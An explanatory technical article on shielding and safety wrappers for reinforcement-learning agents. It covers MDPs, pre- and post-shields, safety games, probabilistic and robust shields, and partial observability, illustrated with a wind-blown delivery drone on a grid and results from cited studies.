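# Shielding actions and altering observations to keep reinforcement-learning agents safe

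## How a safety wrapper sits between an agent and its environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, gradually favouring actions that earn more numerical reward. A safety wrapper is software that sits between the agent and its environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, such as a simulated maze or a robot's surroundings. Some wrappers block a dangerous action or replace it with a safe one. Others change what the agent observes so that it chooses a safe action.

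### The reinforcement-learning loop

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone flies over a town laid out as a grid. The *true state* s is how the environment actually is, which in the simplest version is the cell the drone occupies. An *action* a is a move north, east, south or west. Wind makes the result uncertain. In one cell near a building, a move north takes the drone north with probability p, and the wind carries it diagonally into the building with probability 1 − p.

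At each time step t, the agent receives an *observation* oₜ, the information it gets about the true state, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a *reward* rₜ₊₁, a number such as +1 for a delivery or −1 for a crash. Many papers use s for both the state and the observation because they assume that the agent sees the true state exactly. State and observation need separate names here because they can differ when a position sensor is faulty or a wrapper deliberately alters the observation.

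The standard mathematical model of the loop is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In the notation of *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), an MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of possible starting states S₀, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on its observation. When the agent can see the whole state, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

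The agent's objective is to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ normally lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward counts for about 14 percent less if it arrives 15 steps later. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Many learning algorithms estimate Q from experience and favour the action with the highest estimate.

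### Why trial and error gives no safety guarantee

This loop does not prevent the agent from taking dangerous actions. During training, the agent learns what an action does by taking it, so if the penalty for a crash is the only sign of danger, the agent receives it only after crashing.

More training does not guarantee safety, because an optimal policy can still be dangerous. The expected return averages over good and bad outcomes. Suppose the drone earns 1 for a delivery and −1 for a crash, and a short route between two buildings carries a 5 percent risk of crashing. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, starting from when the drone would arrive by the short route, that route has an expected return of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A perfectly safe detour that takes 15 steps longer has a return of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. An agent that has learned its task perfectly therefore takes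 the short route and crashes on an average of one flight in twenty.

In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing a drone, and an agent with no wrapper learned the shortest and narrowest path, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside a field of lava. Averaged over five runs, the unprotected agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Exploration may have caused some of those falls, so the drone's path is better evidence of how a policy behaves after training.

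A further difficulty is that an ordinary policy returns an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and gives no warning that the input is unfamiliar (Spieker, 2021, *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*).

### Penalties and cost limits

The obvious remedy is to make crashes more expensive. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, write the penalised reward as

r(s, a) − β · max(h(s), 0)

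where h(s) is positive in an unsafe state and measures how bad the violation is, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A small β can permit violations, they note, and a large one can make the policy over-cautious. The drone shows why no single value will do. For the detour to beat the gap, a crash must cost more than about 1.8. If the detour takes 30 extra steps instead of 15, the figure rises to about 4.2. And if even the safest route carries a 1 percent risk, a penalty of 200 keeps the drone on the ground for good, since staying put earns 0 and every flight has a negative expected return. *CSPO* (2026) makes the general point: penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, and smooth penalties typically match the original constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

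A *constrained MDP* tracks costs separately from rewards, and the agent maximises its return subject to a limit d on the expected total cost. The designer no longer has to weigh crashes against deliveries, only to decide how many crashes are tolerable. Goodall and Belardinelli object that the limit holds only in expectation. A limit of 0.01 crashes per flight allows an average of one crash in a hundred flights, and that crash could happen on the first flight. Some algorithms enforce the limit by adjusting a penalty weight during training, which spares the designer from tuning it but, according to Zhang and colleagues, makes the optimisation problem unstable.

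Penalties and cost limits work by changing what the agent learns, whereas a wrapper can leave the task reward unchanged and intervene when the agent acts. The better choice depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard enforcement where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving, but acknowledges that this requires an accurate model and tolerance for conservative behaviour. Softer methods suit constraints that express preferences, or training in simulation. The review advises combining the two, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter at execution. This combination suits an agent that trains in simulation, but a robot that learns while doing its job needs the filter from its first step.

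### Three places for a wrapper

Gymnasium, a Python library that many reinforcement-learning programs use, represents an environment as an object whose *step* method executes the agent's action and returns the next observation and reward. According to *Gymnasium* (2024), only this method moves the simulation forward, so every action has to pass through it. A wrapper encloses the environment and provides its own step method, leaving the environment's code unchanged. The library's documentation, Gymnasium's *Wrappers*, lists transforming actions, observations and rewards as the common uses. Programmers can chain several wrappers, for instance one that cleans up a sensor reading and another that checks the action.

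Spieker distinguishes three points at which a safety wrapper can act, one of which is the path from the environment to the agent. A wrapper at this point is a function f: S → S that takes the observed state and gives the agent a modified one. An *observation mask* is a wrapper of this type that hides or replaces parts of the observation. On a windy day, it might show the drone a wall in place of the gap. The agent can still choose any action, so the protection depends on how its policy responds to the wall. Spieker asks for the smallest change that satisfies the safety constraints, because a large one can lead the agent to an action that does not suit the true state.

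The wrapper acts on the path from the agent to the environment as a function f: S × A → A, which takes the state and the agent's chosen action and returns the action to execute. Safety at that step doesn't depend on the policy's choice, because the environment receives only the action the wrapper returns. An *override* occurs when the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. The agent may not be told of an override, in which case it credits the reward to an action that was never executed.

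The last place a wrapper can sit is inside the agent's action selection. For an agent with n possible actions, the wrapper is a function f: S → ℝⁿ that assigns each action a score, and the program multiplies the policy network's outputs by these scores before the agent selects an action. A score of 0 removes an action; otherwise, a lower score discourages it and a higher score encourages it. Because the environment executes the action the agent selected, the reward corresponds to that action.

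Wrappers on the two outer paths are *environment-side*. They treat the agent as a black box, so they work just as well when nobody can inspect its code. A wrapper inside action selection is *agent-side*, and installing it requires access to the agent's internals.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

A *shield* is a wrapper that permits only actions judged safe by a model of the environment. The idea comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. Its goal was an agent that learns the best policy it can while satisfying a logical safety specification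 in both training and use, however slowly the learning converges. Others had similar ideas independently, and Könighofer and colleagues mention Fulton and Platzer, who used a theorem prover for a related purpose.

A shield evaluates an action by what it can lead to. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so keeping up speed becomes unsafe well before anything has visibly gone wrong. In the probabilistic version, an action's risk is the probability, under the shield's model, of later reaching an unsafe state even if every subsequent action is as safe as possible. The shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold δ. It should block only actions that exceed the threshold, a requirement that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference.

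A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer define them as follows, with slightly simplified notation:

pre(s) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ }

post(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and otherwise f(s, a)

The designer chooses the fallback f, which may be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the pre-shield offers the agent the least risky actions.

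The same safety rule can produce quite different behaviour in a pre-shield and a post-shield. Suppose a policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe. A pre-shield that masks actions using the formula in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) sets the unsafe probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. A post-shield that falls back on the third move gives 0.3 and 0.7, and overrides the agent half the time. The pre-shield preserves the policy's relative preference between the safe moves, while the post-shield transfers all of the unsafe move's probability to the move the policy favoured least. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this effect by letting the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one.

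A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted or forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have such versions, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and also with a fixed, already trained policy. Pranger and Könighofer supply both as Gymnasium wrappers. The post-shield sits on Spieker's path from agent to environment. Spieker likens the pre-shield to the wrapper on the observation path because it stands before the agent, but it works more like the mask inside the agent, since it restricts the choice of action and leaves the observation of the environment unchanged. Where the action is a continuous command, such as a motor speed, a *safety filter* replaces the post-shield and changes an unsafe command into a safe one, often the nearest.

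These protections depend on the model of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision and still fail if the vision system has misclassified an obstacle. The kind of evidence for a wrapper's safety therefore matters. Mathematical proofs cover every case their assumptions allow, but cannot establish that a particular robot meets those assumptions. Simulation experiments measure violations and lost reward over very many attempts, but in worlds simpler than the real one. Robot experiments add real cameras and motors, usually with far fewer trials. Tests with false observations measure the danger that a changed observation will steer the agent into harm. Agents in practical use come closest to the conditions that matter, but it is hardest to tell what they would have done without the wrapper.

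## Proofs for shields computed from a model of the environment

The strongest guarantee a shield can give is that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, whatever the environment does. To prove this, the designer needs a model that lists every state, the actions available in each, and every possible outcome of each action, but the model need not include the outcomes' probabilities.

### The safety game

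The designer starts with a safety rule, such as "the drone never hits a building", and marks every state that breaks it as unsafe. Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For "the drone lands within 30 minutes", the designer adds a clock to each state, so that flying over the same cell after 25 minutes and after 31 minutes are two different states, and only the later one is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states, can track such conditions. Combining it with the model turns any rule that something bad must never happen into a set of states to avoid. "The drone eventually arrives" is a different kind of rule, because no flight of finite length can prove it broken. A shield can still help by keeping the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, such as those where the battery is too low.

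The next step is to treat the drone's flight as a game between the agent and an opponent that represents the environment. The agent picks an action, and the opponent picks whichever of that action's possible outcomes is worst for the agent. A state is *dangerous* if the opponent can force a crash from it no matter what the agent does. An algorithm finds the dangerous states by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. It repeatedly adds every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome already in the set, and stops when there are no more states to add.

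A simplified version of the delivery grid in Könighofer and colleagues illustrates the passes. Columns 1 to 5 run from west to east and rows A to E from south to north. A building fills cells 5A to 5D. The drone can fly north or east, and a southwest wind may push either move diagonally to the northeast. From 4A, a move north leads to 4B or, in a gust, to 5B, which is inside the building. A move east leads to 5A or 5B. Both moves can end in a crash, so the first pass marks 4A as dangerous, and 4B and 4C for the same reason. Cell 4D is safe because a move north from there leads to 4E or 5E, both north of the building. The second pass marks 3A and 3B, because a gust can carry the drone from them to 4B and 4C respectively, whichever move it makes. The third pass marks 2A, and the fourth marks no new cells.

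| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| **D** | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| **C** | safe | safe | safe | pass 1 | building |
| **B** | safe | safe | pass 2 | pass 1 | building |
| **A** | safe | pass 3 | pass 2 | pass 1 | building |

The shield permits an action only if every cell it could lead to is safe. In 1A, four columns from the building, the shield already blocks the move east, because that move could end in 2A. If the drone could also fly west, it would have more ways to escape, and the dangerous area could only shrink or stay the same.

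The proof is by induction. Every safe cell has at least one action whose outcomes are all safe, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked the cell. The shield permits only such actions, so a drone that starts in a safe cell is in a safe cell after every move. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it holds even for an agent that has just begun to learn. The shield is no stricter than necessary, because every action it blocks has an outcome from which the opponent can force a crash. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

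Könighofer and colleagues tried such a shield on a grid with a second drone, which they modeled as trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never broke the rule during training, as the proof implies for a simulation that follows the model. It also converged in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward. The proof does not cover learning speed, and they attribute the improvement to the shield taking over collision avoidance, the hard part of the task.

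### Risk thresholds and time horizons

Worst-case reasoning ignores how likely events are. A crash from 2A requires three gusts in a row, yet the shield ranks 2A no better than 4A. The method can stop working altogether when sensors or motors occasionally fail, because if a failure is possible at every step, there may be no action that is safe against all of them.

A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities of the MDP instead. Let x(s, h) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s if the agent acts as safely as possible. This probability is 1 for an unsafe state, and 0 for any other state when h = 0. In all other cases,

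x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum is the risk of action a, which the shield compares with the threshold δ. A program can start from h = 0 and work up to any horizon, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

Suppose gusts push 5 percent of moves off course and the horizon is ten steps. From 4A, the drone's safest plan is to fly north three times, with a 5 percent chance of hitting the building each time, for a total risk of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The risk is about 0.7 percent from 3A and 0.05³, or one in 8,000, from 2A. The safety game forbids all three cells, whereas a probabilistic shield with δ = 0.01 allows 2A and 3A but still forbids 4A.

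The horizon matters because small risks add up. A crash risk of one in a thousand per step comes to 2 percent over 20 steps and 63 percent over 1,000, and in the long run a crash is certain. Without a time limit, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

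For the wind simulation described earlier, they computed shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew all the way around the building and earned less reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still took the path between the buildings but stayed a little further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

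### Why checking each action does not limit total risk

Even if every action stays within a risk threshold, the risk over the whole mission can exceed it, as another example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. At each of four steps, the agent can take action A, which is always safe, or action B, which leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The total probability of reaching an unsafe state may not exceed 0.1, so the agent can use B at most once. Using it twice gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and four times gives 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

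Suppose the agent has used B at the first step and survived. Counting only future risk, the risk of using B again and then only A is 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.1 permits it. The same calculation applies at the third and fourth steps. Although each check is correct, the agent can take more than three times the permitted risk in total.

The designer could make the shield remember earlier risks and permit B only once. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields are hard to compute and that they block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. Banning B outright would work in this example, but in other environments it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though a safe policy exists. Könighofer and colleagues instead permit B whenever the specification can still be met from the present state, and acknowledge that the agent may then exceed the limit. Whether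 that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. An operator deciding whether a hovering drone should fly on cares about the risk still to come, but a regulator who tolerates one crash in ten missions cares about the total risk, which this shield does not control.

The first probabilistic shields had the same weakness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) compares each action with the safest one available. Its shield permits action a if k · risk(s, a) is no greater than the lowest risk of any action in that state, where k is a number between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. The rule always leaves the agent an action to take, even where every action is risky. However, it doesn't limit the total risk, and if some action carries no risk, as A does, it blocks every risky alternative for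 any k above 0.

### A limit on what any shield can guarantee

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call a policy safe if its total probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, counted from the start, is at most a limit ν. They require a shield to make every policy safe and to leave every policy that is already safe unchanged. For ν = 0, the shield from the safety game meets both requirements. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there is an environment in which no shield meets both requirements.

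Their counterexample has only five states. A coin flip sends the agent into either a left or a right room. Each room offers a harmless action and a bad one that always leads to an unsafe state, and the limit is ν = 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms is safe, because the agent enters that room half the time, which keeps the risk within the limit. A policy that takes the bad action in both rooms always reaches an unsafe state.

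Suppose the agent is in the left room and picks the bad action. The shield has a record of the agent's path but no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the bad action only on the left. If it permits the action, then by the same reasoning it must also permit the bad action on the right, so it fails to stop the policy that takes the bad action in both rooms.

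A designer can still have one of the two guarantees in full. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield keeps a running total of the extra risk taken compared with the safest choices, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. It switches to the safest actions when the next choice would push the total past the limit. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1, which reaches the limit. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. In the two-room example, the total reaches only 0.5 on either path, so the shield permits the bad action in both rooms. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it allows some unsafe ones.

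The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the policy takes the greatest possible risk wherever it has not been observed. It permits a risky action only after the agent's safe choices have offset this assumed risk. In the four-step example, the formula blocks B for three steps and permits it at the fourth. This shield makes every policy safe, but in Heck and colleagues' tests it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions.

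*Saturated* shields lie between these extremes. They are safe, but would become unsafe if they permitted any further policy. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the bad action only on the left and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues build toward such a shield from a record of an agent's choices. Their program starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then considers each recorded choice, together with the path leading to it, and permits that choice if even the most dangerous policy this would allow stays within the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

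The record can come from earlier runs or grow while the agent works. If it grows while the agent works, the shield must change only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, it could allow the bad action in whichever room the agent entered, and the policy would fail every time.

This approach takes memory and time. Heck and colleagues measured both on a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states and a limit of 0.2, using an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. They compared the approach with a shield that permits any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest available risk.

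| Shield | Probability of harm | Choices left unchanged | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| Safest actions only | 0.000 | 20.7% | 2,700 | 1.7 MB |
| Fixed margin for each action | 0.240 | about 100% | 2,600 | 1.9 MB |
| Built from a record, ignores the path | 0.054 | 23.9% | 1,200 | 193.9 MB |
| Built while running, remembers the path | 0.160 | 53.8% | 700 | 431.6 MB |
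| Built from a record, remembers the path | 0.200 | 65.6% | 1,600 | 228.6 MB |

The fixed-margin shield had no effect on this agent. The path-remembering shield built from a record used the entire allowance and left about three times as many choices unchanged as the strictest shield. On a larger map with 87,000 states, the fixed margin happened to do better, keeping the probability of harm at 0.139 and leaving 91.5 percent of choices unchanged, against 74.3 percent for the shield built from a record. But the fixed margin does not guarantee such a result, and it had let the agent exceed the limit on the smaller map.

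### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shielding is that all these guarantees depend on the model being accurate. A shield can fail because of a misclassified obstacle or a wrong probability. If gusts in the grid example push 10 percent of moves off course instead of the 5 percent the model assumes, the true risk from 4A is about 27 percent, not 14, and the risk from 2A is eight times what the shield calculated.

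One reply is to use a model with fewer assumptions. The safety game contains no probabilities, so a wrong estimate of how often gusts occur cannot affect it. It still fails if the designer leaves out something that can happen, such as a west wind that carries the drone from the safe cell 4D into the building. Another reply is that the model has to be right only about what affects safety. The designer has to check the wind and the positions of buildings but can ignore parcels and rewards. This makes the model easier to check, but it does not show that the check was thorough.

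*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty about the transition probabilities into the model. The method samples each action in each state many times and calculates a range for each probability. If an action has caused no harm in 10 trials, the usual 95 percent interval still includes harm probabilities of up to 31 percent. The upper end falls to 0.37 percent after 1,000 harmless trials and 0.018 percent after 20,000. The method then treats shielding as a game against an opponent who may pick any probabilities within the ranges.

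The shield also tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. Before each action, the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state. An unsafe state must get a budget of 1, and the expected value of these budgets, under the worst-case probabilities in the ranges, may not exceed the current budget. In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the 0.1 chance of failure uses the whole budget, so it continues with a budget of 0 and can take only A. If the data only narrowed B's failure rate to between 8 and 12 percent, the worst case would exceed the budget. The agent could still choose B at random with a probability of up to 5/6, since 5/6 × 0.12 = 0.1.

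Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, a shielded agent can still match the reward of any safe policy, apart from a gap that vanishes when the program calculates the minimum risks exactly. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the shield in that proof has to assess a choice without information about the agent's plans, while here the agent commits in advance. In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its budget of 0.5 between the rooms before the coin lands, and the budget covers the bad action in only one of them.

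The guarantee holds if the ranges contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues aimed for 95 percent confidence that all of them do. With 1,000 uncertain transitions, this requires each range to be wrong no more than once in 20,000 times. No amount of sampling can show that an event is impossible, so the designer must also know in advance which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability that any of them could have.

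The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell short of it with small and medium samples, even when the agents using them earned high rewards. With few samples, agents using the robust shields earned less, and in a slippery version of Pacman the probability ranges were at first too wide for any shield to meet the limit. The safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is too few to detect rare failures, so the evidence for safety is mainly the proof.

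The 95 percent confidence applies only to the environment that produced the samples. If that was a simulator with gentler wind than the real town, more sampling narrows the ranges without correcting them. Collecting the samples also requires trying dangerous actions.

### Learning the model during training

When no simulator is available, the agent has to learn the transition probabilities while it acts. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their program counts how often each transition occurs as the agent learns. Every 1,000 episodes, it uses these counts to update a range for each probability and computes a new shield.

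If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 percent and the threshold is 20 percent, a *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower figure and permits it. A robust shield can prevent the agent from ever learning that an action is harmless, because it treats an unexplored action like one known to be risky. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5 percent of steps when it explores at random. In two of their five environments, an agent that obeyed the shield even while exploring failed to find better routes.

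This exception removes any strict guarantee during training, and the threshold does not cap the total risk afterwards. The shield keeps no memory of past risks, and where no action meets the threshold, it permits those closest to the safest. Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in environments with 202 to 2,000 states. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, the final policy was unsafe in about 8 percent of episodes, although the threshold was 5 percent. The shield was mostly permitting actions that missed the threshold because none met it. It also kept the agent on a mediocre route, because frequent visits had narrowed the probability ranges there, while better routes still looked risky for lack of data. The shield worked much better in a task where the agent flies past a gravity well. The unshielded policy crashed in 99.2 percent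 of episodes and the shielded one in about 4 percent.

These experiments also show that a shield can fail to prevent harm when its horizon is too short. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping, then follows it for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1 percent of episodes ended in harm. With horizons of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and no episodes ended in harm. Near the gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced crashes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but it also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24. The best interval between updates depended on the environment, as less frequent updates made the aircraft policy safer but the gravity policy more dangerous.

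### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Another way to look further ahead is to judge an entire manoeuvre at once. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection", is called an *option*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) start from a set of logical rules that gives the probability that a single action is safe. They then train a *critic*, a program that estimates the probability that a whole option will finish safely. The critic learns from experience, so no one has to supply the transition probabilities.

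The critic relies on the relation that an option finishes safely if and only if its first action is safe and the option then either ends or continues safely. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, this relation has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly from any starting guess reaches that solution in at most N rounds. The calculation in the proof requires the transition probabilities, which the critic has to replace with samples. The theorem therefore shows that the quantity the critic estimates is well defined, but it does not bound the error of a trained critic or the agent's total risk.

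The method also makes risky options less likely without ruling them out. It multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.9 to an option that finishes safely only 20 percent of the time, and 0.1 to a perfectly safe option. After reweighting, the agent still picks the risky option, which a strict shield would have blocked, 64 percent of the time.

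Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town, with four ready-made options, correct rules and noise-free sensors. On a map of 43 × 43 cells, pedestrians sometimes blocked the shortest route, and a military zone was always off limits. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero. With a critic that learned along with the policy, the agent committed 83 percent fewer violations than an agent with a cost limit and 87 percent fewer than one with no protection. An agent whose shield judged single steps also committed few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal.

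A smaller map gives a fairer comparison, because agents solved the task with both kinds of shield. On this map the agent had a 30 percent chance at each step of repeating its previous move, which made late braking dangerous. Judging whole options reduced violations by 98 percent with a pretrained critic and by 75 percent with one that learned during the task. Pretraining requires experience of the same map, so 75 percent is the better estimate for an agent that cannot train there beforehand.

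### Limits of scale and the Tempest tool

Even a correct model can be too large to analyse. Two drones on a 20 × 20 grid can be in 160,000 combinations of positions. If the model also records which of 30 parcels they have delivered, the number of states grows to about 170 trillion. Collisions do not depend on parcels, so the shield can ignore that information. In the experiments of Jansen and colleagues, the part of the model relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Continuous quantities such as speed are a further difficulty, because the designer has to divide them into steps or use other techniques, such as projection or barrier functions.

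Building the model also takes expertise that many reinforcement-learning researchers do not have. Pranger and Könighofer believe Tempest is the only tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Users previously had to run it from the command line and copy the results into their own programs. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, which connects Tempest to Python. The user supplies a safety property, a threshold, and a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. The program calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and the pre-shield or post-shield looks up the results later.

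The user normally has to write a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. An error in that function would make the shield look up the risks of the wrong state. Pranger and Könighofer avoid this step in Minigrid Safe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery floors, actions that sometimes repeat and other moving characters. The software generates the PRISM model directly from the grid world, so the two match by construction. If there are other characters, the software models them as opponents and solves a game. Such calculations approach the true risk gradually and can underestimate it if they stop too early, so Pranger and Könighofer added methods to Tempest that guarantee correct results for games as well.

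In the lava world described earlier, where the agent had a 10 percent chance of slipping, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few violations, and the agents earned high rewards early in training. In another environment, the agent had to get past a patrolling adversary. With a shield threshold of 0, it quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary, while an unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably. These tests show that the calculation works when the model is right, but not how well it would work with a wrong model, because the software's model always matches the environment. Tempest stores each state separately when it computes a shield, which for now restricts it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact representation and to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator.

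## Proofs for shields that cannot see the true state

The proofs so far assume that the shield has access to the environment's true state. A real shield must rely on sensors, and when they are wrong, it can approve a harmful action even if its model and calculations are correct.

In the delivery grid, suppose the drone is in cell 4D, directly west of the building, but its position sensor reports 3D. The shield looks up 3D and permits a move east, because from there the drone could only end up in 4D or 4E, which are both safe. But from 4D, the same move takes the drone into the building at 5D unless a gust carries it past the corner to 5E.

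### Beliefs and sets of possible states

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. The model includes, for each state s, the probability Z(o | s) that the agent receives observation o there. A *belief* b gives the probability of each state, based on all the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

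b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1

The sum over the states s where the agent might have been gives the probability that the action led to s′. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to states that would often produce the observation.

Suppose a hovering drone is equally likely to be in 3D or 4D, and its sensor reports the correct column 90 percent of the time and one column too far west the other 10 percent. After a reading of 3D, the probability that the drone is in 3D rises from 50 to 90 percent. A second such reading raises it to almost 99 percent if the sensor's errors are independent. If the same glare could cause both errors, the second reading adds little information, and 99 percent is too high.

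A cruder summary is the *belief support*, the set of states with probability above zero. In the example, it is {3D, 4D} before and after both readings. Updating it requires no probabilities. The new set contains every state that the action could have reached from a state in the old set and that could have produced the observation.

### Acting safely in every possible state

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield on these sets of possible states. There are infinitely many beliefs, and finding the policy with the highest reward is in general undecidable even with a complete model. Ensuring safety is easier, because whether a crash is possible depends only on which states have a probability above zero. The number of sets is finite, though the 25 cells of the delivery grid form almost 34 million of them.

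The method resembles the safety game but uses sets of states instead of single states. A set is *winning* if some policy is certain to avoid every unsafe state and reaches the goal with probability 1, whichever state in the set is the true one. The shield permits an action only if every set that could follow it is winning. For {3D, 4D}, it blocks the move east and permits the move north, which ends in row E from either cell.

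A set of possible states is winning only if a single action is safe in all of them, so checking that each state has its own safe action is not enough. For example, a robot in a corridor may be beside either the left or the right wall without knowing which. It could steer away from the wall if it knew which one was near, but no single move is safe in both cases. This set is not winning, so the shield blocks earlier actions that could lead to it.

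Carr and colleagues state that every policy that obeys the shield avoids all unsafe states. This requires the model to include every transition that can happen; extra ones only make the shield stricter. To guarantee that the agent also reaches its goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, and the agent must keep trying all permitted actions. Even then, there is no limit on how long it may take. The model must also include every reading the sensor can produce in each state. A designer who wrongly assumes that the drone's sensor is exact gets the set {3D} instead of {3D, 4D}, and the drone crashes as before.

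### Learning with the shield, and without it afterwards

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six small grid worlds, such as a maze with hidden traps and a rover with limited fuel. According to the appendix of the 2022 preprint of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, the models had 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took 2 to 167 seconds to compute. Averaged over the six worlds, an agent trained with the REINFORCE algorithm broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield and in none with it.

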